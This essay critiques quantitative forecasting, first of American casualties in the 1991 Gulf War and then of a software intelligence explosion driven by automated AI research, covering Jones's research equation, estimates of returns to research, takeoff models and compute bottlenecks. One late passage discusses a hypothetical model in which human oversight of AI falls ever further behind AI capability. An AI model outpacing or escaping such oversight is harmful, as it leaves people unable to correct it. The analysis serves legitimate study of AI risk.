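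Dupuy also overrated the Iraqi soldiers. He had estimated that Israeli troops were 3.43 times as effective as Iraqi troops in 1973 but, according to the Dupuy Institute, he assumed that Iraq's army had improved during its war with Iran in the 1980s. In March 1991 he reviewed his forecast and said he had underestimated the effect of the bombing, the surprise the Coalition achieved and its superiority in combat effectiveness. He then reran the model with new assumptions and got just under 500 casualties for the ground war. He did not publish the details of that run, and a modeller who knows the answer can usually find assumptions that produce it. Davis and Blumenthal had remarked that combat models are sometimes better at describing a battle afterwards than at predicting it, because nobody knows the values of some key variables in advance.

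The Pentagon's early figures were probably based on a frontal attack on Kuwait with a single Army corps. Partly from fear of the casualties, the government chose a larger force and a flanking attack through the desert. If the forecast helped to change the plan, the low losses don't prove it was wrong about the original one. But this doesn't excuse the estimates of 20,000 that military staff were still producing in December and February, after the plan had changed.

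The models also suited the Gulf War poorly. Davis and Blumenthal complained that in November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack, most of the models in use dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive. Few analysts could explain what a successful attack would need, or how best to use bombers to support it.

### Skill, technology and the will to fight

Errors in troop numbers don't fully explain why the forecasts were too high. The military analyst Stephen Biddle points out that the Coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967, which was one of the most one-sided victories on record and the precedent some forecasters had in mind. Even a forecaster who used that loss rate, the most favourable precedent available, would have predicted a rate more than ten times too high.

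Biddle (1996) argued in *Victory Misunderstood* that superior Western technology and the weakness of the Iraqi army multiplied each other, and that neither alone explained the Coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi units made mistakes such as preparing their positions badly and failing to give adequate warning of attacks, and the Coalition's new weapons made those mistakes far more deadly than in earlier wars. He argued that the same weapons would have achieved much less against a skilled defender.

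Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) defends this with results from a detailed combat simulation. American losses rose about tenfold when he removed the Americans' advanced technology but left the Iraqi mistakes in place, and more than twentyfold when he removed the mistakes but kept the technology. Applying one battle's results to a whole war is crude, but ten to twenty times the actual 148 deaths is roughly 1,500 to 3,000, which falls within Epstein's range. On Biddle's account, Epstein forecast a fairly ordinary armoured war, but in the real one the Americans benefited from both advanced technology and Iraqi mistakes, a combination no army had had before.

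Daryl Press disagreed with Biddle, arguing that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough. He cited a battle at Wadi Al Batin in which Iraqi tanks hit American ones at close range but, he said, couldn't penetrate them. Biddle replied that at least 76 Iraqi tanks had scored only four to eleven hits in total there and had destroyed four American tanks, so better gunners could have done real damage. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts complained that Biddle's case rested almost entirely on a computer reconstruction of a single battle. That is unfair, since the simulations take up about eight of the article's 40 pages, and Biddle also cites exercises in California in which highly skilled troops with Iraqi-type equipment regularly defeat American units. Still, the tenfold and twentyfold figures do come from a simulation, and many combat models got this war wrong, which is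 a reason to treat the figures with some caution.

Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, puts much more weight on the Iraqis' state of mind. He argues that most of them had little or no intention of fighting, and that they had lost most of whatever will they had before the bombing began. Before the war, soldiers often got a week at home for every three or four at the front, and large numbers never came back. The remnants of one company surrendered to a newspaper reporter. In his view, the war mainly showed how easy it is to overrun an army that lacks effective plans, leaders or morale.

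Mueller's account fits the conscripts near the Saudi border better than it fits the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, parts of which stood and fought, though badly. The two explanations may describe different parts of the same army. Skill and morale are hard to measure before a war, so a planner who had read both explanations in 1990 would still have had to guess.

### Does Epstein's reply save his model?

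For *Doomsday for War Forecasts*, published just after the war, the Los Angeles Times asked several experts about their predictions. Epstein answered that the Iraqis hadn't resisted, and that "if the war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply."

He has a point, because his forecast of losses was conditional on the Iraqi army fighting. It didn't fight, so the result doesn't refute the forecast or show that his equations would have failed against determined resistance.

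However, the public wanted to know how many Americans would die if the United States attacked, and that depended partly on how likely the Iraqis were to give up. Epstein presented the low end of his range, 1,049 deaths, as the best case. If he can decide afterwards that any much easier victory was not a war, then no low death toll could count against the model.

The reply also leaves out a threshold in Epstein's model. When a defender's losses exceed it, the defender withdraws faster. Mass surrender isn't the same as withdrawal, but a modeller could have set the threshold very low as a rough stand-in for it. Epstein's inputs, not his equations, ruled out a near-bloodless war. His defence therefore works better for the equations than for the range he published, which is what people used.

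Forecasts that were too high also caused problems. Mueller argues that overestimates of the Iraqi army led to a great deal of unnecessary bombing, delayed the ground attack and contributed to civilian deaths after the war. He also grants that the huge force assembled in response helped the Coalition rout the Iraqis without killing many of them. Anderson thinks the Army's casualty estimates led it to prioritize medical support over combat power. Planners may still prefer to err on the high side, since having too few hospital beds is worse than having too many, but they should label that margin separately from the forecast.

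### A good forecast by judgement

Mearsheimer came closest on deaths, without using a model. *Liberation in Less Than a Week* (Mearsheimer 1991) predicted that the ground war would take under a week and probably kill fewer than 1,000 Americans. He wrote it three weeks after the bombing began, when he knew more than Posen and Epstein had in 1990, but he had published much the same forecast two days before the bombing.

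He argued that the Iraqis were poor at mobile armoured battles, that American tanks and artillery were far better, and that Iraq effectively had no air force left. These are close to the two factors that Biddle later combined. He was less accurate about the course of the fighting. He expected the Americans to break through on a short stretch of the Saudi-Kuwaiti border. He thought this would probably be the only large battle, and that the Republican Guard would stay out of it in southern Iraq. Instead, American forces swept through the desert to the west and fought Republican Guard divisions.

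The forecast of "fewer than 1,000" deaths was also easier to get right than it looks, because it would have been just as correct with 900 deaths as with 148. Its upper limit was just below the bottom of Epstein's range. If 1,020 Americans had died, both forecasts would have missed by a few dozen, and the case would not be remembered as a contest between judgement and models.

Other forecasters who relied on judgement did badly. The defence consultant Edward Luttwak warned Congress that thousands would die, and the Center for Defense Information, a private research group, predicted at least 10,000 deaths in a 12-week drive to Baghdad that never took place. The academic modellers' forecasts were more accurate than the Pentagon's and, as Brookings notes, nearly all of them correctly predicted a short, decisive war with far fewer American casualties than Korea or Vietnam. Epstein's figures were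 several times too high, but they could still have helped a politician judge whether Kuwait would become another Vietnam.

One war can show that a particular range was too narrow, but it isn't enough to show which method is best, especially when most of the forecasters made the same mistake about Iraqi resistance and their errors were therefore not independent. The Dupuy Institute has considered the odds of making three correct forecasts in a row, for the Gulf War, Bosnia and the insurgency in Iraq. If each had a one-in-three chance, the odds would be 1 in 27, but using that figure requires counting the Gulf forecast as correct. The insurgency forecast also used a different method. According to the institute's *Forecasting the Iraqi Insurgency* (2016), its researchers compared past cases instead of running Dupuy's combat model.

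Forecasters were more cautious before the 2003 war with Iraq. Brookings' *Overthrowing Saddam* called the 1991 experience "chastening" and gave a wide range of about 100 to 5,000 American deaths, depending on whether the Iraqi army collapsed or fought hard in the cities. It reached these figures partly by scaling up losses from Panama in 1989 and Somalia in 1993. About 140 Americans died in the invasion, near the bottom of the range. But the paper's forecast of what would follow was too confident. It asserted that the war would not become a quagmire even in the worst case, yet American troops fought an insurgency for years, and most of their deaths came after the invasion.

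### The base of sand

Davis and Blumenthal wrote *The Base of Sand Problem* in March 1990 and updated it in mid-February 1991. Both versions came before the ground war, so the paper was not a reaction to the failed forecasts, although people often discuss it as one. It argued that the Defense Department was spending heavily on faster computers and networked war games but took little interest in whether the models' assumptions about combat were true.

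Two of their complaints are directly relevant to the Gulf estimates. Funding bodies preferred detailed models that calculated the effect of one weapon on another, which added many uncertain parameters. When analysts added up the results, they often got loss rates far higher than any in recorded history. Military organisations also often judged a new model by whether it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster, or whether it agreed with the impressions of the most senior officer concerned, and a model could pass both tests while being wrong about actual wars.

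Davis and Blumenthal blamed poor theory and methods, software problems, and a lack of contact between groups such as historians, modellers and commanders. Above all, they blamed the absence of a real military science and of anyone in charge of creating one. They proposed an Office of Military Science to pay for historical research, journals, comparisons between models and "countermodeling". It would publish disagreements as well as results. They did not want it to certify models centrally, which they thought would lead to "bureaucratic mischief".

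They also wanted modellers to distinguish research models, which collect knowledge and rival theories of combat, from simpler application models for particular decisions. Modellers should check detailed calculations against higher-level evidence, such as the historical loss rates of whole divisions. That check takes little effort, and it would have exposed some of the implausible loss rates without anyone first having to find the faulty parameter.

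The Defense Department did act, though mainly on the technology. In 1991 it set up a Defense Modeling and Simulation Office, which became best known for standards that let different simulations work together. *Theater Analysis and Modeling in an Era of Uncertainty* (Bennett, Gardiner and colleagues, 1994), a study for the Pentagon's net assessment office, found that military models still relied heavily on Cold War assumptions. Most handled training and troop cohesion poorly and treated campaigns as continuous, ignoring sudden breakthroughs. Studies still reached contradictory results, partly because analysts had not agreed on how to deal with these problems.

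The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) argued that the Pentagon's models had the same weaknesses as those of the 1990s, and that often only their designers knew what data and theories they contained. The institute, a competitor, overstates the earlier failure when it says that the Pentagon's Gulf War forecasts were off by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts of 20,000 to 30,000 casualties were 33 to 49 times too high. The institute also had to correct its account of two of the simulations after their developers objected.

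One reader, writing as someone involved in the Army's modelling, replied that since 2007 the Army had tested its campaign models by checking whether they could reproduce the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is a weaker test than a forecast because the modellers already know how the invasion went. But it compares a model with a real war, and many of the models Davis and Blumenthal described were never compared with one.

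## How do takeoff models turn research effort into a speed of progress?

The US Army could at least check its campaign models against a war that had already happened. Takeoff models describe a period that hasn't come yet, so their builders have borrowed an equation from economics. The economist Charles Jones published it in 1995 as part of a theory of how research raises productivity:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

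Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a coefficient for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, it increases the speed by only about 52%, because some researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results.

The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A halves the growth rate. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Jones therefore attributed the exponential rise of technology to a growing population.

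For technology to grow at a constant rate, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. Each doubling of researchers then produces λ/β doublings of technology, a ratio called the returns to research, or r. It seems to be low in the American economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, report that productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 while research inputs grew by 5.15%, which suggests an r of about 0.27.

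Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power that runs the AI researchers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so L = CA. Put this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, which we can call k. That leaves:

dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

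This p is the growth exponent and is unrelated to the p in the attrition equations. (Ord calls it r, which most other papers use for λ/β.) The growth rate is now kA^(p−1). If p is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so p > 1 is the same condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, and each doubling of the workforce produces r further doublings of efficiency. If r is above 1, there is a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps accelerating AI progress while the hardware stays fixed. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving but at a falling percentage rate.

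However, the strength of the acceleration depends on β as well as r. Since p − 1 = β(r − 1), an r of 1.2 means a p of 1.2 if β is 1, but only 1.05 if β is 0.25.

### Small changes in p, large changes in the date

When p is above 1, the equation predicts that A will reach infinity on a particular date. Ord shows how to find that date by adding up the time each small improvement takes. An improvement of size dA takes dA/(kA^p) years, so if k and the starting value of A are both 1, the total from 1 to infinity is 1/(p − 1) years. If p is 1 or less, the total time is infinite, so A never reaches infinity.

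| p | Years until software is 10 times better | Years until it is a million times better | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.4 | 19.9 | never |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 13.8 | never |
| 1.05 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 5 |

An analyst who puts p at 1.1, give or take 0.05, gets a range of about 7 to 20 years for the last column. With a possible error of 0.1, the range is 5 years to never. The date depends on how far p is above 1, and when p is close to 1, even a small error is large compared with that distance. A Monte Carlo simulation doesn't help, and if some draws give no date, the modeller can't even calculate an average.

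Waiting for more data is of limited help in estimating p. The models with p = 1.05 and p = 1.1 both reach a tenfold improvement after about two years, only about six weeks apart, yet they reach infinity ten years apart. Nobody measures software efficiency precisely enough to detect a six-week difference.

In the middle column, the wait for a millionfold improvement only about doubles between p = 1.05 and p = 1.2, so forecasts of a large but finite improvement are more reliable. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes progress would actually become infinite. Supporters of these models claim only that the curve may fit for some important stretch before something stops it. Ord also argues that infinite progress is harder to reach than the models suggest, because they leave out how long each round of improvement takes.

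### Where the estimates of r come from

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so researchers estimate r from periods when people did the work. They need measures of research effort and progress for the same years.

Erdil and colleagues, who worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, had their best software data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day, and progress by how much less computation the program needed to play equally well. Between 2013 and 2024, daily tests grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%. Dividing efficiency growth by test growth gives an r of about 2.4, far above the threshold. When they instead fitted the whole equation to the same data, allowing for random jumps, they got 0.83, which is below the threshold, with a standard error of 0.15. They trust the second estimate more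 because simple division works best when effort and progress both grow at steady rates.

The chess estimate uses 255 measurements of progress, while the estimates for four other fields use only one each, an average doubling time over several years. In those four fields, research effort was measured by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. Because there was so little data, these estimates started from very wide ranges for the unknown numbers and used the single measurement to narrow them.

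| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months (2012–2022) | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months (2015–2019) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years (1998–2018) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| SAT solvers, which test logical formulas | 2 years (1997–2018) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

Some of these inputs are rough. Erdil and colleagues got the two-year figure for SAT solvers by combining the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware with a one-sentence claim, in another paper's abstract, that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

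The separate exponents are even less certain than r. For computer vision, the 90% range for λ is 0.29 to 6.02. When effort and progress both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. American productivity data have almost the same problem. Their 67 years of figures provide about as much information for separating the exponents as three independent observations would, and they don't even rule out that research effort had no effect. Lanchester's exponents were hard to estimate from Kursk for a similar reason, because the armies' sizes rose and fell together. But p depends on the difference between λ and β, so a forecaster who knows only their ratio can say whether progress would accelerate but not how quickly.

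A later Epoch AI study, Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), applied the same approach to language models. Its central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lay wholly above 1. Ho and Whitfill put little trust in these numbers. Counting papers on language misses ideas that language models use from other fields, such as residual connections from computer vision. If the missing research grew more slowly than the research they counted, the true r is higher than their estimate.

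Another estimate of r uses OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 130% a year, staff at 85%, and training efficiency at 110%. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, total inputs grew at about 115%, so r is roughly 0.95, just below the threshold.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 by way of 4

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025, relying heavily on Epoch's estimates, that returns to software research might be high enough for an explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) then tried to calculate its size by taking Epoch's figure for computer vision and adjusting it step by step for the ways an automated laboratory would differ.

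| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's figure for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods improve AI after its main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever-larger hardware to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Good ideas become scarcer by 2030 | 1.2 |

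The reason for each adjustment is sensible, but the sizes of several are judgements. For the first, Davidson and Houlden multiplied by 2, a value between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. With the other steps kept in proportion, using 1.7 would have given a final r of about 1.0, and using 2.5 would have given 1.5.

They then allowed r to be up to three times higher or lower, from 0.4 to 3.6, and concluded that progress had about a 60% chance of accelerating after full automation. That percentage follows from the range, because they spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, and 58% of that scale between 0.4 and 3.6 lies above 1.

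Their model also has a ceiling, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software of the first fully automated laboratory. As software approaches the ceiling, r falls steadily to zero. This removes the infinity and weakens the feedback well before software reaches the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, r drops to 1 after a sixth of those orders of magnitude. With their median value for duplicated effort, the pace has risen by only a little over a tenth by then.

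Most of the speed in such a run comes from another input, the jump in software progress that Davidson and Houlden assume occurs as soon as AI takes over the research. At that point, 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, replace each human researcher. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times as fast as its recent pace, with a median of 8. They based this partly on a survey of five researchers, whose answers implied a multiple of about 10 or 28, depending on how the question was asked. A simple economic model gave 15.

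Davidson and Houlden's headline result is a chance of about 60% that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software, this requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. Their range for the initial jump in speed already gives a 60% chance of a sixfold or greater increase. Values of r well above or below 1.2 change individual runs, but the debate about r has drawn attention away from the size of the initial jump, a guess that matters at least as much. Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

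### Will AI researchers run short of computers?

The largest disagreement over r is about experiments. An AI company that suddenly has a million AI researchers still has the same chips to test their ideas on. Davidson and Houlden cut r from 4 to 3 to account for this. They argue that the most important experiments use about as much computing power as the largest training runs, and that companies haven't been able to run more of these experiments in recent years anyway, because training runs grew along with the supply of chips.

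Ho and Whitfill consider a much larger cut to r. They suppose that research output depends on labour to the power of one-third multiplied by computing power to the power of two-thirds. If computing power is fixed, only labour can grow, so r falls by a factor of three and all their central estimates drop below 1. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 instead, their range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.66 to 1.05.

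The cut would be larger if extra labour were useless without extra computing power. Ho and Whitfill point out that there would then be no explosion, whatever the value of λ/β. But AI researchers might learn to get more out of small experiments, which would make the cut smaller. Ho and Whitfill would like companies to give randomly chosen researchers more or less computing power and see how much they discover. That seems a better use of effort than another estimate from paper counts.

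Many of the published central estimates fall between 1 and 2, but they are not independent. Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch's number, and Ho and Whitfill reused Epoch's method and the same kind of data. If counting authors is a poor measure of research effort, all of these estimates are wrong for the same reason. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates AI's efficiency from the range of tasks it can do. It estimates 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52, which is still consistent with either outcome.

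### What larger models add

The simple equation starts on the day AI takes over all the research, and it assumes the number of chips stays fixed. Davidson's full takeoff model of 2023 also covers the years before that day, spending on chips, and research into better hardware.

Davidson's model starts with a guess at the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's best guess was that this is 10,000 times the amount needed for AI that can do 20% of them. As effective compute grows from the lower amount to the higher one, AI does a growing share of hardware and software research. The model uses a version of Jones's equation to calculate how much this effort improves software, which raises effective compute again. In the model, AI therefore speeds up research long before it can do all of it.

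Davidson gave about a 25% chance that AI would cross the gap in less than a year. He would have raised this to about 40% if the training requirement, one of the model's least certain inputs, had been 100,000 times lower.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted that AI would be able to do every cognitive task in 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025). When *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reran it with newer settings, full automation of the economy became likely by 2030. Epoch AI had found that the inputs to AI were growing five times faster than the model assumed. Tests and surveys also suggested that AI could already do roughly 1% to 10% of the tasks in AI research, which implied a lower training requirement.

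The forecast moved by about a decade while the basic equations stayed the same. The model first went wrong on how fast companies would scale up AI, which people could observe at the time. This error had little to do with Davidson's account of the feedback loop, whether or not that account is right.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects AI research to the whole economy. One part of the model calculates the effective compute produced by investment in chips and research. Another uses that effective compute to calculate the share of work that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do it. The last part calculates economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI. C, a constant in the simple equation, grows in *GATE* as automation makes the economy richer and AI a better investment. Tasks that AI can't yet do, limits on energy, and delays in building factories and data centres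 slow this loop.

In Epoch's model, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest. The planner wants to maximise people's consumption over time and, in the standard version, knows exactly how AI will develop. Real investors don't know this, and Epoch expects that uncertainty would make them invest less. An optional setting allows for this. The standard results are therefore better evidence of how much investment would be worthwhile under the model's assumptions than of how much companies will invest.

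Epoch lists many omissions in its model. The model leaves out the supply of training data, treats better algorithms as a single number, and allows no new kinds of work or productivity growth outside AI. Depending on the setting the user picks, workers who lose their tasks to AI either all move smoothly to other tasks or never work again. Adding the economy answers the objection that C isn't fixed, but each addition brings new coefficients and equations that modelers have to defend.

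### The 2026 case for an explosion

The most prominent recent use of the simple equation is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and Davidson. They argue that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one.

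Part of their evidence is Anthropic's report that the share of research and development tasks that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They also estimate how large an AI workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one test, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens to do work that would take a person a day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily capacity is equivalent to about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people these companies employ.

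To calculate the speed of an explosion, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so p is 1.39 and each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in recent years. After about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today. They leave out any initial jump from the sudden arrival of millions of AI researchers, which makes the estimate cautious in that respect.

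It is much less cautious about λ. Ord says λ should be no more than 1, since it stands for duplicated effort. At its value of 1.40, doubling the researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. If we keep its r and first doubling time but lower λ to 1, the wait for a tenfold speed-up grows from 17 months to 23. If we lower λ to 0.3, as Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions imply once they allow for fixed computing power, the wait grows to six years. The historical data barely constrain λ, so we should be far less confident in the 17-month figure than in the conclusion that an explosion is possible.

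Chan and colleagues say the figure holds only if r stays at its estimated level and nothing else limits progress. They describe the evidence on computing power as mixed, and accept that an explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Training data might run short in fields such as biology, where AI can't quickly check its own answers. A training run can take three months or more, and nobody has measured how much such delays would slow automated research.

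They list reasons why r might be wrong in either direction. Historical estimates come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from larger computers, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and a few brilliant AI researchers might achieve things that any number of mediocre ones couldn't. Both would make r too low.

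Chan and colleagues don't expect the equation to hold throughout an explosion. Economists have tested it on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates Chan and colleagues apply it to. It implies that unlimited labour would produce unlimited progress in a finite time, which can't be right, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. With their numbers, the equation gives infinitely good software after 19 months, two months after the tenfold speed-up.

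They also accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software nears physical limits, but say it's uncertain how much progress is possible before then. The 17-month calculation keeps r constant while software improves about 360-fold. If r instead fell steadily as software approached a ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, progress from the same starting values would peak at between four and five times today's pace and never reach ten times.

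## How much depends on the form of the equations?

The standard equation predicts infinitely good software after 19 months. Nobody expects that, so the equation must stop describing AI research at some earlier point. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that in 1960 three researchers fitted the same kind of curve to two thousand years of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population was still finite when Li and colleagues wrote, a month before that date, so a long record of past data had not made the curve a reliable forecast.

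Several researchers have since kept the assumption that AI speeds up AI research and changed only the equations. Some of the resulting equations reach infinite values at a specific date and others don't, even when they start from the same numbers.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord replaces the kA^p of the standard equation with any function f(A) that stays positive. The time to infinity is still the sum of the times for each small improvement:

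∫ dA/f(A), from the starting value of A to infinity

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity on a particular date, which Ord calls a singularity. Otherwise, A never reaches infinity.

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity, although this can't happen when f(A) is a power of A. If f(A) is A log A, for example, the growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A grows faster than any exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which increases without limit, so A is finite at every time.

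The table compares exponential growth with two accelerating equations: a version of A log A (middle row) and the standard equation with p = 1.1 (last row). The two accelerating equations start with the same growth rate, and better software at first raises that rate equally in both.

| Growth rate per year | Years until 10 times better | Until a million times better | Until a trillion times better | Until infinity |
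|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 27.6 | never |
| 1 + 0.1 log A | 2.1 | 8.7 | 13.3 | never |
| A^0.1 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 10 |

The two accelerating equations reach a tenfold improvement less than a week apart. By then, no plausible measurement of software would let an observer determine which equation was right.

Ord thinks A log A could describe real research if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grew. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But only a narrow range of equations gives faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, and raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 is enough to produce one. If A log A were the only way to avoid a singularity, Ord would treat it as a minor exception.

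### How long each round takes

In a differential equation, every improvement feeds back into research at once. In practice, somebody has to design the next system, train it and put it to work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. It could be seconds for an AI that rewrites the software around itself, months for a new training method, and decades for a new way of making chips.

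If the generation time is fixed, a singularity is impossible however large each step is, because after n rounds A has received only n finite improvements. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. If each round takes a year instead, A grows much faster than exponentially but stays finite. It is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442.

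A singularity becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter. Ord proves that A reaches infinity in finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period
- the improvements add up to infinity.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI now thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of four years.

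Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two processes. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and only adds 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity, even though it adds far less to A each round, because only its round times have a finite total.

The singularity looks much less important once the example has dates. If both processes start at A = 1, the one without a singularity passes 2, 8 and 2,048 and reaches a number with 620 digits in 25 months. The one with a singularity takes about 100 years to reach that number, and A is still below 500 a year before it does. You can tell very little from whether an equation has a singularity about how fast A grows in any period that people would plan for.

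Ord expects the generation time to hit a floor, since some steps need a minimum amount of time. In Solomonoff's example, a floor of one month removes the singularity, but a year after it would have happened, computers are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start. If each generation improves AI by a constant percentage, growth would speed up as the generation time shortened, become a fast exponential once it hit the floor, and slow as AI neared some ceiling.

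Li and colleagues get a similar result by adding a delay to the standard equation, so that AI researchers benefit from an improvement only some time after its discovery. Any fixed delay removes the singularity. But with a delay of three months and Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The AI Futures Model now also includes a delay, for retraining.

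None of this makes the process safe. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year, which Ord considers dangerous. Li and colleagues construct a case in which AI capability grows only exponentially and nearly all of the AI workforce eventually moves to overseeing AI, but oversight still keeps falling further behind. Their oversight equation is hypothetical, so this shows only that removing the singularity isn't enough to ensure safety.

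What A measures also matters. If software efficiency grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so two people looking at the same data can disagree about whether progress is "exponential". If a quantity goes to infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm, but even a singularity may mean little. Ord points out that METR's time horizon could go to infinity simply because an AI had stopped failing at the kinds of task in the test. Such an AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

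### When experiments need chips as well as researchers

These equations treat research effort as one quantity, which grows with the number of AI researchers. If experiments also need chips and the number of chips is fixed, the outcome depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimising company will use about σ% more computing power per worker.

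When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is below 1, the shortage puts a ceiling on the speed of research, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, calculates the ceiling with a standard formula:

speed = [½C^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

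C is computing power and L is labour, both set to 1 at today's levels. The table uses the formula to show how many times faster research becomes when C is fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | about 320,000 | none |

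The value of σ in the top row is close to an estimate for American manufacturing that Epoch AI had used to argue that a software explosion would end quickly. Davidson objects that such estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Within that range, all the values of σ give nearly the same result. The results diverge only after labour has grown by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and nobody has observed an industry in which that happened while its equipment stayed the same.

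Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition r > 1 applies. If σ is 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1, as in Ho and Whitfill's cut by a factor of three. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. Tadepalli explicitly leaves the compute bottleneck out of the model that gave an r of 1.07.

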